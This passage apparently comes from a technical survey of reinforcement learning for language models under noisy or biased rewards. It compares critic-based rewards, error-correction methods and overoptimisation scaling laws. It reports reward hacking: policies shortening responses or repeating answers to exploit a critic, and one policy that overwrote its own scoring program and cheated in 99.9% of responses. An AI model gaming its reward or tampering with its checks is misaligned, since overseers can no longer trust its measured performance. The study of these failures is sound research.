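| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 14% |
| 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 40% |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 62% |
| 5,120 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 76% |

After 256 tokens, the critic could predict which problems the policy would solve but could hardly tell correct attempts at the same problem from incorrect ones. It got better at this later in the response. At 4,096 tokens, its within-problem AUC was 0.84 even for responses still in progress, so reading off a finished answer doesn't explain the improvement, though this result comes from only 30 problems.

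*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that generate text by refining a noisy draft. The critic's predictions are near chance at the first step and almost perfect in the last third. But a critic that predicts the outcome well may still misjudge the effect of each step. *TPPO* (2026) shows examples where an ordinary PPO critic predicts that the chance of success rises when sampled continuations show that it falls, or the reverse. RFPO partly avoids this weakness by taking its reward from the last token.

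Accurate ranking also doesn't determine where to put the threshold. Across nine versions of the critic saved during training, the best threshold varied from 0.46 to 1.08, even though the critic's target was always between 0 and 1. Explained variance closely tracked within-problem AUC (correlation 0.91) and was a good guide to correctness here because the verifier was mostly right.

### Parity with PPO

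Li and colleagues trained the same starting policy for 300 more steps with RFPO and with PPO. PPO continued to use the verifier and update its critic. In a third run, each response was equally likely to get its reward from the verifier or the frozen critic. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 16 attempts per problem. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Policy | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
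|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| PPO, verifier only | 25.2 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| Half verifier, half critic | 22.7 | 21.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| RFPO, critic only | 25.4 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

RFPO averaged 41.1% and PPO 41.8%, which Li and colleagues describe as parity. But PPO gained only 1.8 points over the starting policy, so the two had little room to differ. Randomly sampling 16 attempts gives each average a standard error of up to about 0.85 points, so RFPO's average isn't clearly different from PPO's or the starting policy's. Most of the improvement had come earlier, when PPO with verifier rewards raised the average from 35.5% to 40.0%.

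The gap is clearer on the training problems. Under PPO, the share of responses that the verifier accepted rose from 52.2% to 55.8%. In the three RFPO runs, it rose from about 52% to 53–54%. The frozen critic gave the policy a usable reward, but training with it raised the verifier's acceptance rate less than training with the verifier itself did.

RFPO had an average validation score of 47.6%, compared with 46.6% for PPO, when both had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left about half of RFPO's training responses unfinished. With one run per method, the difference could be chance. In principle, a critic can reward a promising response that the verifier rejects for lack of an answer. But Li and colleagues had recalibrated the critic for this limit, and its average reward stayed within 0.014 of the verifier's acceptance rate, so it wasn't simply rewarding more responses.

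Freezing the critic made each step 28% faster and saved about 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. The PPO run that produced the critic had taken about 900 GPU-hours, so the critic would need to be used for many steps, or in several runs, to save as much compute as that run took.

### The critic's bias against long responses

The critic gave longer responses lower scores even when they were just as correct. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43. Among correct responses that didn't reach the length limit, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increased. The verifier didn't reward brevity, so the critic probably learned to score longer responses lower because they failed more often.

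Training the policy on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps. Validation accuracy had fallen 17 points by then and 32 points by step 230. The average score went from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it, so the reward rose while the policy got worse. This run used an earlier critic and a longer token limit. With the final critic, training on the raw score shortened responses by 35% in 87 steps.

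With a fixed threshold of 0.6 and no length offsets, responses still became 20% shorter in 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 4 points.

Li and colleagues then removed the threshold and varied how strongly they corrected for length. They measured this strength by comparing the correction's spread within a group of responses with the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The starting policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026 in this evaluation, and PPO with verifier rewards peaked at 25.0%.

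| Strength of length correction | Peak accuracy, % | Final accuracy, % | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |

The strongest correction produced the highest peak of any run in the study, 29.2%, and the lowest final accuracy, 16.2%. A peak is the best of many noisy measurements on 30 problems. Adjusting for this lowers the peak to 25.7%, still above the 21.4–22.7% of the RFPO runs with a threshold. The critic's score may contain information that the 0-or-1 reward discards, but the policy lost the gain in accuracy by the end of training.

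Correcting for length more strongly made the policy write longer responses instead of shorter ones. One offset per length can't fully remove the bias, because correct and incorrect responses need different offsets. With RFPO's offsets, the correlation between length and score is still −0.26 among correct responses and becomes +0.22 among incorrect ones.

In the run that peaked at 29.2%, the policy began to repeat its answer. The average response stated it about 2 times at the start and 68 times by step 250, when 91% of responses never finished their reasoning. The common warning signs did not reveal this, since the average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout and the policy's entropy hardly changed. Validation accuracy did fall, and its decline closely matched the rise in repeated answers.

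A threshold removes most of the incentive behind these changes. Take two correct responses, a short one with a score of 0.92 and a long one with 0.61. If the raw score is the reward, the short one receives 0.31 more, which encourages the policy to cut its reasoning. With a threshold of 0.5215, both receive a reward of 1. Gao and colleagues' limit on step scores works for the same reason, since the policy gains nothing from pushing a score past the cut-off. With both the offsets and the threshold, response length in the three main RFPO runs stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps.

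### Drift and failure with short limits

The calibrated reward also became less accurate as training continued. At the start, the critic rewarded 0.5 to 1 percentage point more responses than the verifier would have accepted. By step 300 the excess was 4.5 to 5.4 points, as false positives increasingly outnumbered false negatives. The critic's ranking of correct and incorrect responses showed no significant decline, so the main problem was the fixed threshold. In the run that took half its rewards from the verifier, the excess among the responses scored by the critic was only 2.6 points. The threshold could also be reset periodically with fresh labels, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

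A limit of 1,024 tokens caused a much larger failure. Only 0.7% of responses finished, and only 21% of those scoring above the threshold were correct. In a training run with this limit, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while validation accuracy with a full-length budget fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. That run used the raw score as its reward, so the lack of calibration may have contributed.

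The critic looked far better when Li and colleagues cut long responses to 1,024 tokens after the policy had written them, with 88% of the responses it scored above the threshold being correct. The policy doesn't know the limit while it writes, so the text the critic sees should be much the same in both cases. The difference is probably in what counts as correct, since a response cut off afterwards can still be judged by its eventual answer. The critic predicts whether a response would succeed if it continued, which is a poor reward for a response that has to stop. Its within-problem AUC at this length is also only 0.60, so it gives the policy little guidance about which attempt at a problem is better.

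### A critic trained on correct labels

RFPO's critic learned from a verifier that was mostly correct, and the 512 labels used for calibration came from the same verifier. The study therefore shows how much a critic can learn about correctness and how a policy can exploit the critic, but not that a critic can correct a biased reward. Calibration wouldn't reveal a bias the critic learned from the verifier, because it measures agreement with the verifier.

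A critic is more likely to correct random errors. If wrong answers have their labels flipped at a rate of 0.1 and right answers at a rate of 0.2, an ideal critic would score finished answers at 0.1 and 0.8. Any threshold between those scores would recover the true labels of 0 and 1. But the policy also needs the least help with random errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that randomly flipping up to 30% of correct labels leaves the direction of the policy update unchanged. Rewards that favour one kind of response on every prompt, such as the kind a learned reward model prefers, do measurably worse. Using a critic's scores instead of noisy labels could therefore replace random errors that average out with systematic errors that persist.

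Wrong answer keys scattered across unrelated problems are a more promising case because the critic can also learn from the correct keys for other problems. Li and colleagues didn't train a critic on such keys. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' work on simulated robots, where the network often received the true reward for similar movements.

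## Corrections that use information from outside the reward

We can't separate the true reward from the bias using observed rewards alone, so a method needs other information to correct reward errors dependably. That information might be the verifier's error rates, a list of features that shouldn't affect the score, or a set of labels that developers trust. These methods are a useful standard for judging the value model because we can see what information each one adds and which errors that information can remove.

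### The backward correction

Suppose developers know that a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, and that the flips are otherwise random. The average observed reward is then $\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r^*$. Solving for $r^*$ suggests replacing each observed reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

An accepted answer now earns 0.9/0.7 = 9/7, and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 = −1/7. A right answer averages 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. It is unbiased if developers know both error rates exactly and the rates sum to less than 1.

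The correction increases the variance of the reward. The gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers grows from 1 to 1/0.7, about 1.43, so the variance roughly doubles. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the gap would be 10 and the variance 100 times that of the uncorrected reward.

Wang, Liu and Li had derived the same formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, building on work about noisy labels in classification. They also covered rewards with more than two levels. A table called the confusion matrix gives the probability that each true level appears as each observed level, and inverting the matrix gives the corrected rewards. They report that the correction raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. Chen and colleagues later extended the matrix to continuous rewards.

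Wang, Liu and Li also estimate the error rates when they are unknown. They combine repeated observations of the same action into a best guess at its true reward, then use that guess to estimate how often the observations are wrong. This only works if the errors vary between observations. A deterministic checker repeats the same errors, so the method would estimate its error rate as zero.

The backward correction can matter more in games than in ordinary language-model training. In a game with a reward at every step, false positives give each worthless step an average reward of ρ0, so an agent can increase its total reward by prolonging the game. The correction removes this incentive by subtracting ρ0. Cai and colleagues extend the correction to step-by-step rewards for language models, where it could stop a policy from gaining reward by adding empty steps.

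When the only reward comes at the end of a response and is flipped at random at constant rates, the average update still points in the right direction. The correction scales up the average update and its noise by the same factor. Its main effect is therefore to give the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which it doesn't rescale.

GRPO cancels the correction. If the verifier accepts four of eight responses, the corrected rewards are 9/7 and −1/7, with a mean of 4/7 and a standard deviation of 5/7. The advantages are then 1 and −1, the same as with the uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of each group's standard deviation.

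### The forward correction and appeals

False-positive rates are often hard to measure, so Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that uses only ρ1. It replaces the advantage of every token in a response with the weight

$$w = \tilde r - (1-\rho_1)$$

With ρ1 = 0.2, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. The update lowers the probability of wrong answers, which makes right answers more likely because the probabilities must sum to one. The expected update is 0.7 times the gradient of the true reward.

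But this weight is the observed reward minus the constant 1 − ρ1, which acts as a baseline. Any other constant would give the same expected update, so the direction of that update doesn't depend on knowing ρ1 either. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the constant still affects real training, which uses finite batches and clipping.

To estimate ρ1 during training, they send a random 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected to TinyV, a small model-based verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses and rejects 400. TinyV re-examines 40 of the rejected ones and overturns 10, which suggests about 100 false negatives in all. The estimate of ρ1 is then

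$$\hat\rho_1 = \frac{100}{100 + 600} \approx 0.14$$

The method averages this estimate over recent updates because the rate changes as the policy changes. It assumes that the checker accepts hardly any wrong answers and that TinyV's verdicts are correct. In one run, TinyV re-examined 9.3% of all responses and overturned the checker's verdict on 27% of those.

Cai and colleagues tested this on four models with a real rule-based checker. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the appeals-only condition, TinyV's verdicts can restore rewards, but training does not use forward correction.

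| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Language model as judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beats the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When one correct answer in eight attempts is enough to count a problem as solved, the full method does better with only two of the four models.

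Appeals alone scored below the plain checker with three of the four models, even though they added information about individual answers. TinyV re-examines only rejected answers, so each mistaken reversal creates a false positive, which tends to do more harm than a false negative. In a separate test with deliberate flips, appeals went to Math-Verify, a stronger rule-based program. Appeals and forward correction together scored 33.5%, while a baseline that used Math-Verify without the correction scored 30.7%.

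### What the corrections fix in practice

Cai and colleagues deliberately flipped rewards at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and report that both corrections came close to training with clean rewards. Training without correction lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 73.9% to 43.9% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With either correction, the model stayed within half a point of its starting score on ARC-Challenge and improved slightly on MMLU.

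Random flips at these rates don't reverse the average update, so the damage probably came from noise in the updates. One possible source is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the checker wrongly accepts one of eight wrong answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6, while the forward correction gives it a weight of only 0.2. If so, the gains would come mostly from reducing this noise.

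Another result fits this explanation. Cai and colleagues gave the forward correction wrong values of ρ1, from 0.1 to 0.3 when the true rate was 0.2, and accuracy hardly changed. They take this as robustness to estimation errors, but we would also expect it if the exact value mattered little. A run with GRPO's standard deviation removed and an arbitrary constant as the baseline would help distinguish the two explanations.

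Neither correction can repair an error that depends on the response. The policy in the earlier example writes "24/2" 40% of the time, "12" 40% and "14" 20%, and the checker accepts only "12". The checker rejects half of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, so ρ1 = 0.5 and ρ0 = 0. The backward correction therefore doubles the reward for "12" and leaves the rewards for "24/2" and "14" at 0.

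| Answer | Logit change under true reward | Under observed reward | After backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24/2 | +0.08 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| 12 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.48 |
| 14 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Right answers now earn 1 on average, as intended, but the policy unlearns "24/2" twice as fast. Cai and colleagues express the remaining bias as a covariance. Among right answers, the checker's verdict varies with which answer the policy wrote, and a formula based on average error rates can't remove that relationship. An appeal to TinyV could, because it may recognise that "24/2" is right. But if only 10% of rejections are appealed, "24/2" would still earn a reward at most one time in ten.

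Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 20.3% and fell to 17.6% without correction, but reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Even in the worst formats, the verifier accepted 55% of right answers, so they still received more reward on average than wrong ones. The result shows that the methods can handle moderate differences in error rates, but the test didn't include a verifier that rejects every answer of one kind.

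### Editing known biases out of a reward model

If developers can name the feature that distorts a reward model's scores, they can try to remove its influence directly. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the reward model's last layer, which multiplies the network's hidden state $h$ by a list of weights $w$ to produce the score.

The method starts from named features such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. An encoder learns to detect each one from differences between pairs of responses, for example in word count, and from rewrites that deliberately lengthen or shorten a response. The researchers then find the direction $C$ in which the hidden state tends to move as the feature increases, and edit the weights:

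$$w' = w - \kappa\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

κ is the strength of the edit, and κ = 1 removes all of the weight along $C$. Suppose the hidden state has only two entries, one for length and one for correctness, with weights of 0.7 and 0.5. A long, wrong response, $h = (1, 0)$, scores 0.7, and a short, correct one, $h = (0, 1)$, scores 0.5. The full edit changes the weights to 0 and 0.5, so the correct response now scores higher.

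In a real network, the direction for length may also carry some information about quality. For each feature, the method therefore chooses the κ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new set of responses, it picks the edits for the features that most affect those responses' scores. This step doesn't need preference labels.

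Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of responses where superficial features can mislead. RRM retrains the reward model instead of editing it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

| Test | Original | RRM | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
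| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, where the original models did much worse than guessing. After several edits they did about as well as guessing, so on that test the edits mostly removed a misleading preference without making the models good at recognising the better response.

They also trained two policies with GRPO, one using the original version of a reward model and the other using the edited version. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. Quality is scored from 1 to 10, and lower sycophancy scores are better.

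| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

These results are better evidence of correction than a higher benchmark score alone. Sycophancy increased in both policies with the original reward model, but with the edited one it fell below its starting level while quality still improved. If the edits had only slowed training, sycophancy would still have increased, but by less. The edits don't cover features missing from the list, though, and the policy may exploit one of those instead.

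### Measuring a judge's bias with human labels

Trusted labels can reveal a bias that nobody identified in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines many labels from a language model judge with a smaller number from people. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

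Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge picks the longer response 62% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. The judge's bias is about 12 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 48%. Pooling all the labels would give 59.5%, because the judge's labels far outnumber the human ones.

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the training loss:

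$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge's pairs}} \ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled pairs}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the judge's label, $z$ is the human label, and $w$ adjusts for differences between the two sets of responses. On average, the two terms with the judge's label cancel, which leaves the loss that human labels would give. Researchers can therefore use the method without knowing whether the judge favours length, confidence or something else.

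The human labels supply all the information about the bias, so their number limits the precision of the correction. In the example, 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, adding the judge's 10,000 labels reduces that only to about 2.0. If they disagree on 12%, the standard error falls to 1.5. The correction could miss a bias in a kind of response that rarely appears among the 500 pairs.

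The adjustment $w$ can also become unstable when the human-labelled responses come from a different model. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under one model than the other, the whole response is about 130 times as likely. Xia and colleagues report results close to those from training entirely on human labels in three tasks: generating text with a given sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

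Labels can also calibrate a judge, so that the answers it scores at 0.7 are right 70% of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a calibrated judge's probability as the reward, and notes that earlier work with probability rewards didn't measure calibration on the policy's own responses during training. Labels from the verifier itself, like the 512 used to calibrate RFPO's critic, can't reveal the verifier's errors.

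### A bottleneck in the reward model

InfoRM, a method from 2024, puts an information bottleneck in the reward model, whereas VRPO puts one in the value model. A reward model trains on raters' comparisons, so a bottleneck there can filter out accidental patterns in the comparisons before those patterns affect any reward. VRPO's value model trains on rewards that already contain the resulting errors.

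InfoRM's bottleneck, like VRPO's, has no information about which features are legitimate, so if raters tend to pick longer responses, training encourages it to keep information about length. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that InfoRM and two other robust reward models gave biased responses a higher average reward than unbiased ones. BiasReducer can remove the preference for length because its developers specified that length shouldn't count.

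| Method | Outside information | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | Both error rates | Average shift and shrinkage from random flips | Differences in error rates between responses |
| Forward correction | False-negative rate | None in the average direction, though it can reduce noise | Differences in error rates between responses |
| Appeals | A second verifier's verdicts | False negatives among the re-examined answers | False positives, unexamined rejections and the second verifier's mistakes |
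| BiasReducer | A list of features and rewrites that vary them | Influence of the listed features on the score | Unlisted biases and poor judgement of quality |
| Xia and colleagues' correction | Human labels for a sample of pairs | The judge's bias on the kinds of response in the sample | Bias on rare or new kinds of response, and the labellers' own biases |
| InfoRM | None beyond the raters' choices | Accidental patterns in the comparisons | Biases that raters share |
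| VRPO | None beyond pretraining | Possibly wrong labels scattered across unrelated prompts | Errors that follow a predictable pattern |

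## Tests that separate correction from smoothing

VRPO might correct wrong rewards, or it might only slow the damage they do. Either could raise a benchmark score, so we need measurements for which the two explanations predict different results.

| Measurement | If the value model corrects | If it only smooths |
|---|---|---|
| Value predictions where the observed reward is wrong | Closer to the true reward | Close to the observed reward or to an average |
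| A planted bias toward some feature of the response | The feature stays rare | The feature spreads, but later |
| Ordinary PPO, slowed down to match | Does worse | Does equally well |
| Raising the policy's λ to 1 | The benefit disappears | Some benefit can remain |
| Average update, compared with the one true rewards would give | The direction moves closer | The direction stays the same |

### Scoring the value model where the reward is wrong

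Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, half of them right, and the checker gets 20 rewards wrong by rejecting 10 right answers and accepting 10 wrong ones. The table compares three value models on the finished responses, with any prediction above 0.5 counted as a 1.

| Value model | Agrees with observed reward | Agrees with true reward | Right on the 20 errors | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
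| Copies the errors | 100 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Predicts 0.8 for right answers, 0.2 for wrong ones | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Predicts the true reward | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

The value model that copies every error has a perfect explained variance, and the one that is always right has the lowest of the three. The middle row, at 0.36, is the best fit a value model can reach here without predicting any errors, so a higher figure would show that it had learned some of them. The rise in VRPO's explained variance could therefore mean that its value model got better at recognising right answers or at predicting the errors.

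A more informative test scores the value model on the responses where the observed and true rewards differ. This requires a trusted verifier for a sample of responses. The score on the remaining responses matters too, because a value model that always predicted the opposite of the observed reward would be right on all 20 errors.

The test should compare only responses to the same problem, as the within-problem AUC that Li and colleagues used for RFPO's critic does. The most useful pairs contain a right answer that the checker rejected and a wrong answer that it accepted. The observed reward ranks these pairs backward, so a value model that usually ranks them correctly must be using other information. A checker that rejects fractions but never accepts a wrong answer produces no such pairs. In that case, we can compare the correct answer "24/2" with the wrong answer "14", since both earned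 0.

Bootstrapping uses predictions from the middle of a response, so the test has to cover unfinished responses too. Researchers can have the policy finish each one 32 times and check the results with the trusted verifier. The share of correct continuations estimates the true chance of success, with a standard error of at most 9 percentage points.

A checker tends to make the same mistake on several answers to one problem, so a test needs more responses than it would if the errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between errors on eight answers to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 1,000 responses to 125 problems, eight for each, measure the error rate about as precisely as 210 independent responses would.

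The test also needs repeating during training, because a value model can lose useful knowledge from pretraining as it fits incorrect rewards. Comparing scores on training problems and new ones would show whether the value model has memorised individual errors.

### Planting errors of known kinds

In ordinary training data, several kinds of error occur together, so researchers can't tell which one a method has dealt with. They can avoid this by starting with a reliable verifier and adding errors themselves. According to Gupta and Joshi, most remedies for verifier errors have been tested against only one kind of error.

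Random reward flips at moderate rates are the easiest case, because the average update still points the right way and smoothing can recover much of the loss. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, random flips lowered the scores of models trained without PPO's limit on probability ratios by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. In a short follow-up, restoring the limit raised the score under noise by about 6 points. The limit uses no information about which rewards are wrong, so this gain can't come from correcting them. A value model that does well under random flips may also be helping without correcting errors.

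Wrong answer keys scattered across unrelated problems are errors the value model could correct. But if the checker rewards a feature of the response, such as an opening phrase, the average update points in the wrong direction. If the value model only smooths the reward, the policy should still adopt the phrase, but later, whereas if it corrects the bias, the phrase should stay about as rare as it was at the start of training.

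The starting policy has to use the phrase occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. The runs also have to be long. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge only around step 250. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Its early attempts failed and became rarer, and stopping the run then would have made the problem look solved. The policy later succeeded and ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses.

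The comparison also needs a run with clean rewards, which VRPO's experiments lacked, to show whether the new value model is better in general.

### Matching the smoothing

A lower learning rate, a larger batch, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy or an earlier stop might do everything a noise-resistant value model does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a set-up that allows a fair comparison. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters, and its score counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score throughout.

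They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average of

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

over the trained policy's responses. If every response it now writes has become 100 times as likely, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

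$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant α describes how fast the policy improves at first, and β describes how quickly errors in the small reward model reduce that improvement. The true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the observed reward keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage after the true reward peaks, when a higher observed reward means a lower true reward.

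If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79, when $d$ is about 4.5. If ordinary PPO ends a run at $d = 10$, the true reward has fallen to 0.79. A smoothed run that moves half as fast ends at $d = 5$, with a true reward of 1.78. Its reward is more than twice as high only because it is at an earlier point on the same curve. Correction would change the curve. For example, if β fell to 0.3, the peak would rise to about 3.1. On the phone task, VRPO's best score was no higher than PPO's, which fits an unchanged curve.

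Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It let the policy collect more observed reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but didn't change the true reward at that distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is also an imperfect basis for comparison. Choosing the best of many samples reached a given true reward at a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. The same problem could arise when comparing two value models. Noisy updates move the policy in directions unrelated to the reward, so a smoother run may earn more true reward at the same KL divergence merely because it moves less in those directions. Plotting true reward against observed reward provides a second check, since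 movement in those directions raises neither.

The comparison should include several kinds of smoothing because their effects can differ. In the 2022 experiments, PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers didn't know why. VRPO's reasoning runs used batches of 128 and a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so reasonable controls would be ordinary PPO with batches of 512 or with half that learning rate.

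A bias can remain even when a correction changes the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in these methods changed the relationship between distance and win rate, but it didn't stop the win rate from eventually declining and may have made the decline worse.

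### Varying λ

At λ = 1, the value model's estimate cancels out of the average update. If a lead over PPO is as large at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.95, it must therefore come from lower noise or from side effects such as clipping.

A lead that appears only when λ is below 1 is weaker evidence of correction, because bootstrapping can also smooth. Two extra value models help distinguish the two effects. One outputs a constant, which weakens early advantages but can't correct anything. The other trains on the true rewards while the policy still receives the wrong ones, which shows roughly how much correction bootstrapping could provide at that λ. If VRPO scores about the same as the constant model, its benefit comes from smoothing. If it closes part of the gap between the constant model and the model trained on true rewards, some of its benefit is probably correction.

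Only the policy's λ should vary in these runs, because changing the λ in the value model's training targets would also change what the value model learns.

### Comparing average updates

The most direct test is to stop training, sample many responses from the current policy, and compute the average update twice, first with the observed rewards and the value model under test, and then with the true rewards. The cosine between the two averages is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

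For the checker that rejects "24/2", smoothing would leave the update's cosine with the true update at 0.33, whereas an update halfway between the observed and true updates would raise it to 0.72. Because 0.33 is positive, a small step along the uncorrected update still raises the true reward, so an early rise in accuracy is not evidence of correction.

Sampling noise lowers any measured cosine, and splitting the responses into halves gives an estimate of how much. Suppose the true-reward updates from the two halves have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, as do the observed-reward updates, but a true-reward update from one half and an observed-reward update from the other have a cosine of 0.4. The adjusted cosine is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Without this adjustment, a value model that only reduced noise would seem to improve the update's direction.

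The result applies to one policy at one moment, so researchers should repeat the measurement several times during training. For a large model, they could restrict it to a sample of the weights.

### Benchmark gains from meaningless rewards

Some models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

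Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down. Once the probability moves too far in one direction, clipping blocks further pushes that way but still allows pushes back. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so on balance clipping pushes the token up. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. In these runs, the share of responses in which Qwen reasoned by writing code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%.

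Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that training mostly strengthens memory of the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

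The next test used long, newly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's accuracy.

Not everyone accepts memorisation as the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on training data presumed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to changes in the policy's entropy. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and tries to locate the layers involved. Some reported gains may also be inflated by baseline scores that are too low. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it up to the level it already reached without a chat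 template, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar discrepancies when they compared published baselines with official or standardised results.

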